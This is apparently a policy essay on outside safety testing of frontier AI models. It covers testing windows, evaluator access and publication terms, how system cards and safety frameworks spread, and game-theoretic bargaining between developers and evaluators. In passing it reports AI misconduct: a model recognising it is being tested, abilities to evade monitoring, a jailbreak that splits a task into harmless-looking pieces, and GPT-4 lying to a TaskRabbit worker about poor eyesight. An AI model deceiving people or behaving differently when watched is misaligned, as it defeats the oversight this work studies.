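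Testers may not be able to work on a model for the whole time they have access to it. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would. Apollo had GPT-6 Astra for three days but could send large numbers of requests on only two of them. It had also received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, but indicated that it had less time than that for testing, and declined to give a formal assessment.

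Some developers report testing time in hours rather than days. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 through more than 1,000 hours of outside red-teaming, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. If these were person-hours, 25 people could have done the work in about one ordinary working week. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that Trajectory Labs had spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Trajectory Labs did not get a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Hours and requests measure effort better than days do, but they don't show how long the testers had to think between attempts or to design new tests.

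Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to rely mostly on existing tests, because they lack the time to build new ones or repeat those that go wrong. AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra partly matches this expectation. AISI developed a new test, which simulated a hacking exercise where the model could attack outside systems, but it could not complete its tests of whether the model evades monitoring during long tasks. It could therefore report that the model had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but not whether it would succeed. AISI said the limited testing time restricted the depth of its analysis.

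Apollo drew a similar conclusion about its three days of access. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in one simulation, but in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it was being tested. Given this and the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. More time would have allowed Apollo to try making the tests more realistic, though simply running more tests that the model recognised would not have solved the problem.

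As models take on longer tasks, a window of a few days also allows fewer tests. OpenAI's experts set GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used web browser without human guidance. After 29 hours, it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. One such test would take up more than half of a three-day window. Irregular, an outside tester, saw no successful attack by the same model on a fully hardened target. The two teams may have used different targets and methods, so time may not explain the difference. Either way, someone who had seen only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

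Testers may also get a different version of the model from the one the public gets. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. With GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so it could not confirm the fix itself. A longer testing period would help only if the developer finished its changes before the period ended.

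### What the Frontier Model Forum says its members do

Since companies disclose so little individually, the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on outside assessments is a useful second source. The report describes three purposes for which the Forum's members might bring in outsiders:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Assessors might rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion that a model is safe.
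- **Robustness** means testing the model by other methods. Assessors might bring their own tests, as METR and Apollo do, or attack the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance when a virologist helps to design a test.

The September 2026 system cards contain clear examples of the last two. Apollo and AISI used their own tests on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI built part of its biology assessment on questions from SecureBio and unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists. Confirmation is harder to find, though it is the closest of the three to what an auditor does. METR reviewed a great deal of information from Anthropic about Mythos 5.1, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Confirmation may be rare because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, rerunning a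 developer's tests takes a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, and the developer may consider some of this too sensitive to share.

The Forum states that its members often have different objectives for outside assessments and different approaches to them. Outside assessors also design their studies differently, and there are no technical standards to make the results comparable. The report covers approaches that members "used or considered", so it may include practices that no company has adopted. It sets no minimum testing time.

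The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, whereas Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability. The two positions are compatible in principle, because the minimum an evaluator needs may be a great deal. But in practice the developer usually decides how much is necessary, and an evaluator can't easily ask for a document it doesn't know exists. Both agree that access should depend on risk. The Forum suggests that checking selected results may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, and that models closer to one may need independent tests as well.

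### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Publication terms vary between agreements, even for the same evaluator. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR had final approval of the text, so it could refuse to put its name to anything it thought misleading. For GPT-5, OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published, so the company could block a text that METR thought accurate. METR disclosed this requirement in the GPT-5 report and added that it had not applied to its other published reports.

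Much of what the public learns about outside tests comes from the developer's own system card. Anthropic printed METR's findings in METR's words in its card for Mythos 5.1, while OpenAI mostly summarised its testers' findings on GPT-6 Astra. Those summaries include some awkward material, such as Apollo's remark that the model's low rates of misbehaviour proved little, and AISI's finding that the model carried out simulated attacks on outsiders' software. This suggests that developers don't publish only praise, though a reader who has only a summary can't tell what the developer left out.

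Evaluators can also publish separately, as AISI and SecureBio did about two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, their findings could inform the public debate but not the decision to release the model. Before launch, evaluators report to the developer, which decides what to do.

There are good reasons to keep some findings private. Full transcripts might reveal how to evade a safeguard or work with a particular pathogen, and OpenAI withheld the name of the browser that GPT-6 Astra broke into because some users might still be unprotected. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that aren't central to the results, but readers usually can't tell whether a detail was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment. METR partly addressed this with Mythos 5.1 by disclosing that it had used an additional source it could not name, and that the source had made it more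 confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers can't check the source, but they know that part of the evidence is missing.

### Shared practices and differences between developers

The most widely supported practices are the least specific. Many companies publish a safety framework, and several let outsiders query a model before release. Far fewer are on record as giving evaluators the model's reasoning, unprotected versions of the model or details of its safeguards, which make such tests informative. The table covers only public evidence, so a company missing from a row may still follow that practice.

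| Practice | Developers with a public record of it |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Twelve companies by December 2025 |
| Letting outsiders query a model before release | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon |
| Letting evaluators read the model's written reasoning | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Letting evaluators test a version without safety training | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Giving AISI and CAISI non-public details of safeguards | OpenAI, Anthropic |
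| Publishing how many days an evaluator had | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model | None known |
| Giving outside evaluators more than 20 business days | None known |

The entries for Amazon, safeguard details and the last two rows are based on Charnock and colleagues, who used public documents from before 2026 and warn that companies may give more access than they disclose. They found no company that appeared to have told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires, but they did find precedents for parts of AL2. OpenAI had let users fine-tune models and see word probabilities, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each offered some control over how a model selects words.

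The differences are smaller between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that disclose most, but an evaluator still couldn't predict from either company's record what access it will get next time. OpenAI has given METR both its shortest and its longest access windows in the table, so the period has varied even for a single evaluator. Anthropic usually names its government testers and says how long they had, but it left AISI out for Mythos 5.1 after including it for Mythos 5.

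OpenAI has also begun to test models before its own staff use them widely. After earlier models misbehaved seriously during a difficult hacking evaluation, it required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, and then restricted its use for an initial period. OpenAI mentions no outside evaluator at that stage. The change addresses the risk that a model does harm inside the company before launch, but outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of how well the tests work.

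## How one company's practice becomes the industry's

OpenAI and Anthropic give outside testers different amounts of access, but they publish similar documents. Both release a system card at launch and have a safety framework built around thresholds. One explanation is that these practices spread without negotiation, because a company adopted each one first, its rivals found copying it easier than inventing an alternative, and after a few launches everyone expected it.

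### Lewis, Schelling and a choice between two formats

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic version of this account in *Convention* (1969), building on work by the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two developers must each choose a format, A or B, for publishing their safety results. Customers and officials can easily compare the companies only if the formats match, so each company gets a payoff of 4 if they match and 1 if they don't. The first number in each cell is the first company's payoff.

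| | Second company uses A | Second company uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First company uses A** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **First company uses B** | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

This is a pure coordination game. Both companies want to use the same format and neither cares which, unlike in the bargaining games, where each prefers a different outcome. Either match is stable, because a company that switched alone would fall from 4 to 1. The difficulty is reaching a match. If the first company thinks the second will use A with probability p, it can expect 1 + 3p from choosing A and 4 − 3p from choosing B. A is better whenever p is above one half, so even a slight reason to expect A is enough for the first company to choose it.

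Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that salience might provide such a reason. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate with each other. Most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. The station was no better for a meeting than many other places, but it was salient, meaning that each person expected the other to think of it. A format that a famous AI company has already used has the same advantage.

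Lewis explained how the solution lasts. He defined a convention as a regular way of behaving that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do. The expectation comes from precedent. Developers that saw one another publish in format A last year will expect format A this year, and they can keep using it without an agreement.

Lewis and Schelling assume that each company knows what it wants. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell allowed for organisations that don't. In 1983 they distinguished three ways in which organisations come to resemble one another, which *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on AI and social institutions, summarises:

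- **Coercive:** organisations yield to rules or to others they depend on, as when a company wants to stay on good terms with a government.
- **Mimetic:** they copy others because they are uncertain. A company that doesn't know how to measure the risk of biological weapons may borrow the method of one that seems to know.
- **Normative:** their staff share a profession, with the same training and the same idea of good work. "Normative" has a narrower meaning here than in Bicchieri's account of social norms.

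These mechanisms should leave different evidence. If companies are responding to pressure, they should act around the time of a demand or deadline. If they are copying one another, later documents should reproduce the details of earlier ones, even the arbitrary ones. If practices spread through the profession, they should follow people who move from one company to another.

### GPT-4 and the spread of system cards

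OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a long document it called a system card. More than four years earlier, researchers at Google had proposed "model cards", short standard documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, credits model cards and "datasheets", the equivalent for training data, with setting the template for later disclosure.

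GPT-4's card also described tests for dangerous capabilities, including an outside test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit. ARC examined whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources. It had early versions of the model rather than the released one, and could not fine-tune them. It found the model ineffective at replicating itself. In one exercise, though, the model got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The press retold this story widely, which probably helped make this kind of outside test the obvious example for other companies.

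ARC ran similar tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models around the same time, so the practice didn't simply pass from OpenAI to its rivals. ARC's evaluation team became METR later that year.

Other developers soon published comparable documents. Anthropic issued a model card with Claude 2 in July 2023, and Google included one in its report on Gemini that December. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, some weeks after the model's release. Anthropic used the name "model card" until early 2025, when it issued a "system card" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the name doesn't improve safety, so this is the sort of convergence Lewis's account predicts. But Google still calls its documents model cards, with no apparent disadvantage, which suggests that companies don't gain much from using the same name.

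The practice of publishing a card spread faster than the outside testing that the card described, because a company can write a card by itself but needs a willing evaluator, a contract and time before launch to arrange an outside test. More than a year after GPT-4's release, the British institute had tested only one frontier model before deployment.

### From one safety framework to twelve

METR's staff proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

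| Date | What happened | Companies with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and sixteen companies promise frameworks at Seoul | 3 |
| Mid-2024 | Naver and Magic publish theirs | 5 |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI publish theirs, xAI's as a draft | 12 |
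| December 2025 | METR updates its count | 12 |
| September 2026 | Zhu collects the frameworks | 12 |

The British government helped draw attention to Anthropic's design. Before the Bletchley summit it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October it issued a guide to what they might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The guide lists nine processes. Many leading companies had already promised in July to follow six of them, but those six did not include the first on the list, "responsible capability scaling", which means setting risk thresholds in advance, attaching safeguards to each one, and preparing to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. The design and name closely resemble those of the policy Anthropic had published 38 days earlier. The government called its list a "potential menu" and said it wasn't recommending any particular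 combination, but a company that had to write a policy quickly now had an official outline to follow.

At Seoul the companies went further and promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Many did so just in time. Amazon's framework is dated 9 February and xAI's draft 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened, and Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft also published theirs that month. The deadline explains this clustering better than convenience alone would, although it had no legal force. It can't explain the first two frameworks, which came out months before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before Seoul, perhaps with that summit in mind.

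The contents of the companies' safety frameworks suggest copying as well as pressure. METR had identified nine components in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in March 2025 it checked whether the nine newer frameworks had them too. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it found that all twelve companies had a process for updating their policies, and eleven promised to protect model weights from theft. Nine had capability thresholds, but only seven said they would try to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. By the December edition, four components had become more common and none had become rarer. For example, all twelve policies included some form of accountability, up from ten.

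The comparison is limited because METR searched the newer policies for what it had found in the older ones. It also counted statements of intent, however weak. *Common Elements* counts Cohere's framework among the twelve, for instance, even though it concentrates on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs, while most of the others focus on catastrophes.

The number of companies with safety frameworks has not changed since early 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of them have frameworks, IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI on its own devices. The other six, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing similar. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended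 that Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, publish a framework. It made the same recommendation to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

Chinese companies adopted some of the language of the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only one to sign at the summit itself, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that a separate set of Chinese commitments used similar wording on testing for severe threats and being open about what models can do. A company can apparently use the shared language without publishing a framework. If matching the others were worth 4 and standing apart only 1, as in the game, the remaining companies should have published frameworks by now.

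### Who carried the practice

METR has been involved at nearly every stage. It ran early tests, proposed safety frameworks and compared the results. It has drafted example frameworks, which it describes as illustrations rather than recommendations, and it offers to advise companies that want to write their own. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments. It also works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Because one small organisation advises so many parties, companies could arrive at similar policies without studying one another closely.

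Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, two months before the first safety framework appeared. The Forum gave developers a place of their own to exchange information, and it published a brief on the components of a safety framework. A company new to the subject could have learned from that brief and METR's lists what its own framework should look like.

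Ideas also spread as people moved between organizations. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and Beth Barnes, who leads METR. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist at the UK's AISI. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024.

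People who write about regulation also move to developers and government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Dean Ball and Michael Chen all contributed to the report on California's law by Ziosi and colleagues. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Ball has joined OpenAI, and Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services.

Staff movement between companies makes it harder to tell imitation from shared professional views. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, but the dates alone don't show whether it copied Anthropic. People at both companies had worked together and knew the same evaluators, so they may have reached similar conclusions separately.

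### Why disclosure is tied to release

GPT-4's card came out with the model, and later cards followed the same timing. This timing makes sense for many products. Carmakers, for example, crash-test a car before selling it because it mainly endangers its users and the people around them. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that powerful AI models are different because they can do harm before launch. A model could be stolen, an employee could misuse it in secret, or it might pursue unintended goals inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research.

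The danger was known when the practice began. The British guide of October 2023 warned that a dangerous system might leak, be stolen or cause harm during internal use, but by then developers had begun to organise their testing and publications around launches.

In the coordination game, a worse arrangement can survive. Suppose each company gets 5 if both report on a regular schedule, 4 if both report at release, and still 1 if they differ. When both report at release, a company that switches alone loses 3. It expects to gain by switching only if it thinks the chance that its rival will switch too is more than 3 in 7, or about 43%, so both companies might prefer the regular schedule and still wait for each other to switch.

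There are several arguments for separating safety reports from model releases. Launches are rushed, and a report that can delay one is likely to be done badly. Reports tied to releases also leave out models that a company never releases, which might be its most capable, and may give the company a reason not to release a model. A company could instead report every three months on all the models it uses, including those available only to its staff.

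There are practical reasons to keep tying reports to launches. Developers already have people, deadlines and approval procedures for each launch, so adding a requirement is easier than building a new process. The public also knows when a launch happens and can see if the card is missing, whereas a late quarterly report might attract little notice. Quarterly reporting would also leave a gap, because a new model could be in internal use for almost three months before anyone outside read about it. Requiring a report before internal use would close that gap but add another rushed deadline, and companies would resist describing products they hadn't announced.

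Laws now reinforce the link between releasing a model and reporting on it. Lawmakers who copy an existing practice tend to copy its timing too. California requires a transparency report before deployment, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. The EU's code of practice asks for a model report by the time of release, and a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* described these reports as "basically system cards". Across the United States, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that mirrored existing company practice had become law, while the most demanding bills had failed.

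Even so, developers and evaluators have begun to schedule some work by date rather than around model launches. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and was not timed to any single launch. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 also calls for a risk report every three to six months. The previous version had called for a full assessment after a large jump in a model's performance or six months of accumulated improvements.

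Publishing regular reports alongside the cards seems better than replacing the cards. A company can use a card at launch to warn people about the model they are about to use, and a regular report to cover what happens inside the company. Doing both duplicates some work, but that matters much less than the risk of learning about a dangerous internal model only when the company decides to sell it.

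### How well the account fits

The account assumes that companies gain by matching one another. This is plausible for a document's outline, because readers know where to look and writers needn't start from nothing. But the contents match much less closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks define risk levels differently and vary in how often they require tests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. Most companies had adopted the general form but little of the detail the assessors were looking for.

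The companies' rules on cyberattacks are a clear example of differing thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would be expected to cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no cyber threshold at all. Customers and officials would find common thresholds more useful than common headings, so the benefits of matching can't fully explain why the companies share headings but not thresholds. Vague or differing thresholds let each company claim to meet similar safety standards while releasing models on its own terms.

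A pure coordination game also requires that nobody minds which arrangement wins. Developers may not care which of two layouts a system card uses, but they do care whether a test lasts three days or four weeks, because a longer test gives the evaluator a better chance of finding something and may delay the launch. Salience doesn't explain the length of tests either. The EU's code supplied an obvious number, 20 business days, yet none of the access windows published for models released in 2026 reached it. If the length were only a convention, it could as easily have settled at 20 days as at five, so coordination doesn't explain why tests are usually short. It also doesn't explain who pays for the staff and computing time they use.

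Finally, companies that follow a convention should want to keep following it as long as the others do. They have kept their frameworks, but they have often loosened the promises in them. Zhu compared successive versions from seven companies and traced 306 important changes to existing commitments. Three-quarters weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. Zhu had an AI model do the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact share is uncertain. In its first framework, for example, OpenAI promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. The second version, from April 2025, had only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI didn't mention the difference in its list of changes.

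Zhu also found that companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened their frameworks, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. He connects this with the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's idea that organisations may display a formal structure to outsiders while running their actual work separately. He doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the staff who write the announcements may simply care most about what is new. A company can easily keep a framework with the usual headings, even after removing some of the promises under them. Giving outsiders access takes time and reduces the developer's control at every launch, so the developer may want to give less of it even when its rivals are keeping their promises of access.

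## Bargaining between parties with unequal resources

A developer about to launch a model would usually prefer a short outside test, and the evaluator would usually prefer a long one. Both may still prefer either length to no test, so the length they agree on may depend on which of them would lose less if they failed to agree.

### Knight's theory

The political scientist Jack Knight, in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992), explained institutions as by-products of conflicts over who gets what. By institutions he meant unwritten norms as well as laws. For informal rules, his argument runs roughly as follows:

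1. Rules distribute benefits. If tests usually last a week, developers launch sooner and evaluators learn less than if tests usually last a month.
2. The parties therefore prefer different rules. Knight expects each of them to seek the rule that gives it the largest share. They needn't intend to create an institution. They may just be trying to get a good deal this time.
3. The party with the better breakdown payoff, meaning what it is left with if there is no agreement, can credibly hold out. It may have savings to live on or someone else to deal with. A threat to walk away is hard to believe from a party that would be ruined by doing so.
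4. The weaker party gives way, because a rule it dislikes is still better for it than no agreement. It doesn't have to think the rule is fair.
5. Repetition turns the result into a shared expectation. If similar parties keep meeting on similarly unequal terms, the weaker ones learn what they can get and stop asking for more. Newcomers learn it from them, and eventually nobody needs to make a threat.

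The last step is the least certain for AI testing because there are so few developers and evaluators. But they deal with each other again at every launch, and an evaluator that asks for a month of access can learn from published system cards that others got a week.

A norm that arises this way can look like one of Lewis's conventions, except that one side would prefer a different rule. Knight also thought informal rules last only as long as people find it in their interest to comply, so a change in the parties' alternatives should unsettle the norm even if everyone remembers the precedent.

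### A bargain over the length of a test

Suppose a developer and an evaluator are negotiating over a test lasting t days. Being able to say that outsiders tested its model is worth 30 to the developer, but it loses 1 for each day of testing, so it gains 30 − t from an agreement. The evaluator gains t, because it learns more each day. If they don't agree, the developer gets d_D and the evaluator gets d_E. These numbers are invented.

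In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to problems of this kind. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their breakdown payoffs, which here is

(30 − t − d_D) × (t − d_E).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

t = (30 − d_D + d_E) / 2.

| Situation | d_D | d_E | Length of test | Developer gets | Evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can do well by releasing the model untested | 20 | 0 | 5 days | 25 | 5 |
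| Releasing the model untested is worthless | 0 | 0 | 15 days | 15 | 15 |
| The developer can do well untested, but the evaluator has other work worth 4 | 20 | 4 | 7 days | 23 | 7 |

In this example, the two sides settle halfway between the shortest test the evaluator would accept and the longest the developer would accept. In the first row, the developer would accept up to 10 days, because a longer test would leave it with less than the 20 it could get without one. The evaluator would accept any length, so they settle on 5 days. If the evaluator has other work worth 4, it refuses anything under 4 days, and the halfway point moves to 7. If the two breakdown payoffs add up to more than 30, no length suits both sides and there is no test.

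Changing either side's breakdown payoff by one unit moves the result by half a day. The second row differs so much from the first only because the developer had 20 units to lose.

Nash derived his solution from four conditions. The parties don't waste any possible gains, and parties in identical positions get identical deals. The outcome stays the same if either party's payoff is measured in different units, or if an option they wouldn't have chosen is removed. These conditions don't describe how the parties negotiate, but in 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had already suggested one way they might.

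Suppose the developer offers 3 days and the evaluator demands 8. The developer's payoff is 27 if the evaluator accepts its offer, 22 if it accepts the evaluator's demand and 20 if the talks fail. It should keep insisting as long as it thinks the chance of failure is below 5 in 7, or about 71%. The evaluator's payoff is 8 if it gets its demand, 3 if it accepts the offer and 0 if the talks fail, so it should insist only if it thinks the chance of failure is below 5 in 8, or about 63%. The evaluator can tolerate less risk, so it makes the next concession. If releasing an untested model were worthless to the developer, the developer's limit would fall to 5 in 27, or about 19%, and it would have to concede instead. The economist John Harsanyi later showed that concessions of this kind lead to Nash's solution.

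### Rules that benefit everyone

Many other theories explain institutions by their benefits to everyone involved. In economics, this argument often relies on the Coase theorem. *Power and Inefficient Institutions* (Busch and Muthoo, 2025) starts from this theorem. Roughly, parties will choose the arrangement with the greatest total benefit if they can bargain effectively and enforce their agreements, and if their wealth doesn't affect how they value the options. Bargaining power then affects only how they share that benefit.

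In the first row of the table, an agreement is worth 30 in total and no agreement is worth 20, so mutual benefit explains why there is a test. But the total is 30 however long the test lasts, so mutual benefit can't explain why it lasts 5 days instead of 9, which both sides would also have accepted. Knight made this objection to theories of mutual benefit in general. He accepted that they could sometimes explain why people end up with a useful institution, but thought they left much of its content unexplained.

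The theories differ more sharply when the parties don't adopt a better arrangement that is available to them. Busch and Muthoo give the example of villages where a few landlords own most of the land and are also the main employers and lenders. Small farms tend to be more productive, so redistributing the land would increase total output. But it would also weaken the landlords' position when they negotiate wages and loans. The landlords refuse because the villagers can't afford to compensate them in advance and can't commit to not using their new bargaining power later.

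Deeper access to models could run into the same problem. Suppose grey-box access would produce benefits worth 8, and the evaluator is willing to let the developer have all of them. The two also negotiate over what the evaluator may publish, and an agreement on that is worth 40 in total. If those talks failed now, the developer would get 30 and the evaluator 0, so they split the remaining 10 equally and the developer gets 35. After a year of deeper access, the evaluator would know the models so well that its public refusal to vouch for one would do real damage. The developer would then get only 10 if the talks failed, so they would split the remaining 30 equally and the developer would get 25. Because it would gain 8 on access but lose 10 on publication, the developer does better to refuse deeper access, even though the two together would be better off by 8.

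The evaluator could save the deal by promising never to ask for better publication terms. But the developer might not be able to enforce that promise, and the evaluator would give up some of its independence by making it. Busch and Muthoo find that large inequality in bargaining power makes beneficial changes of this kind less likely, though slight inequality does not. This could be one reason, besides security, why no outside evaluator is known to have had white-box access to a closed model.

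The best arrangement for a developer and an evaluator might still be bad for everyone else. The formula includes no payoff for people who would suffer from a flaw that a short test missed, except to the extent that the evaluator cares about them.

### AISI's money and its alternatives

AISI is well funded for an organisation of its kind. According to TIME, its initial £100 million gave it about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. But it can't match developers' pay. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI staff below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on hiring in AI safety, gives top salaries of $325,000 for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team and $285,000 for an Anthropic analyst who enforces its safety rules. Star researchers can get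 packages worth millions.

This has had a mixed effect on hiring. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), someone who had worked with the British government described officials suddenly resigning during joint projects. But AISI has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think it has been effective at bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay.

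Lower pay could weaken AISI's bargaining position. A developer that hires one of its testers gains some of the expertise it would otherwise need AISI for. Officials who hope to work for a developer may also be reluctant to annoy it. This is a general risk in regulation, and there is no public evidence that it has affected AISI's tests.

AISI's bigger problem is that its money can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer doesn't want to share it. AISI can still test the model once it is on sale, as anyone can, and only some of the 16 models it had tested by January 2025 were tested before launch. But a test after launch can't influence the decision to launch, and influencing that decision was much of the reason for creating AISI.

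In 2023, AISI's predecessor asked for the companies' model weights and had to drop the request, which TIME called "an early lesson in where the real power lay". Officials decided that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them and risking the access they already had. They also had an economic reason not to press them, because ministers hoped AI would help Britain's weak economy and the companies could expand or withdraw their business there. The companies worried that if they gave their weights to one government, others would ask for them too, including undemocratic ones.

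The weights dispute is only partial evidence for Knight's theory, because officials did not need the weights for the tests they had planned. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that AISI would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights in future. But he also said that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

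### Evaluators who need the next model

Private evaluators depend on access too, and most of them have less money. According to Brundage and colleagues, an evaluator may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would jeopardize its access to future models. Even if the developer makes no threat, an evaluator may soften a sentence in its report because it wants access to the next model.

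Outsiders who test models uninvited are in an even weaker position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led some to call for legal protection for this work.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely control the evaluation process, including what evaluators test, who pays and what the public learns. Kalkar and colleagues don't think paying evaluators solves the problem, because an evaluator hired by the developer has a conflict of interest. An unpaid evaluator that the developer invites in, they argue, may still have to accept limits on what it can report.

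In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their companies, with much the same access as employees. Kalkar and colleagues attribute this to public and political pressure, and note that disagreements over publication have already begun. Embedding could give evaluators much better information, but it could also make them more dependent on the developer, because they would have more to lose if the company ended the arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and avoid payments that depend on the result. Developers may want advance notice of what evaluators plan to disclose and a chance to review it. Negotiating these terms adds expense for both sides, which the side with more lawyers can bear more easily.

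An evaluator can improve its bargaining position by having other valuable work. For example, METR can use public models to continue its research on how long a task AI models can complete by themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI do more besides testing unreleased models, because it can no longer count on early access. After the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI in September, access took 17 days to return. They suggest that AISI help build up British testing companies and lead research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. Their main reason is to keep AISI relevant, but in the bargaining example, having other work also lengthened the test from 5 days to 7.

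### The 2024 dispute over testing terms

Some of the bargaining became public in early 2024, when the Financial Times reported that companies wanted clearer terms for AISI's tests. According to Gale's account of the report, the companies also urged AISI to move faster, and people close to them pointed out that they had no legal duty to change or delay a release because of the tests.

A government spokesperson replied that if AISI found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching", but didn't mention any consequence if a company took no action. The spokesperson also said that AISI would share its findings with developers "as appropriate", which gave them little indication of what they would get in return for waiting.

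The companies had an ordinary business reason to ask what testing involved and how long it would take. A launch has a date, a marketing budget and waiting customers, and it is difficult to plan when the tester can't say how long it needs. AISI was only three months old and still building its tests. According to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, it had set aside £1 million for tools to test jailbreaking and spear-phishing (using personalised messages to trick someone into revealing information or installing malware). A company could have been fully committed to outside testing and still asked these questions.

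But a request for clarity can also be a bargaining move. The companies had already agreed in principle to government testing, and by asking for details before going further, they put the burden on AISI to fit its tests to their schedules. Neither Hogarth nor the spokesperson publicly insisted that launches wait until AISI had finished.

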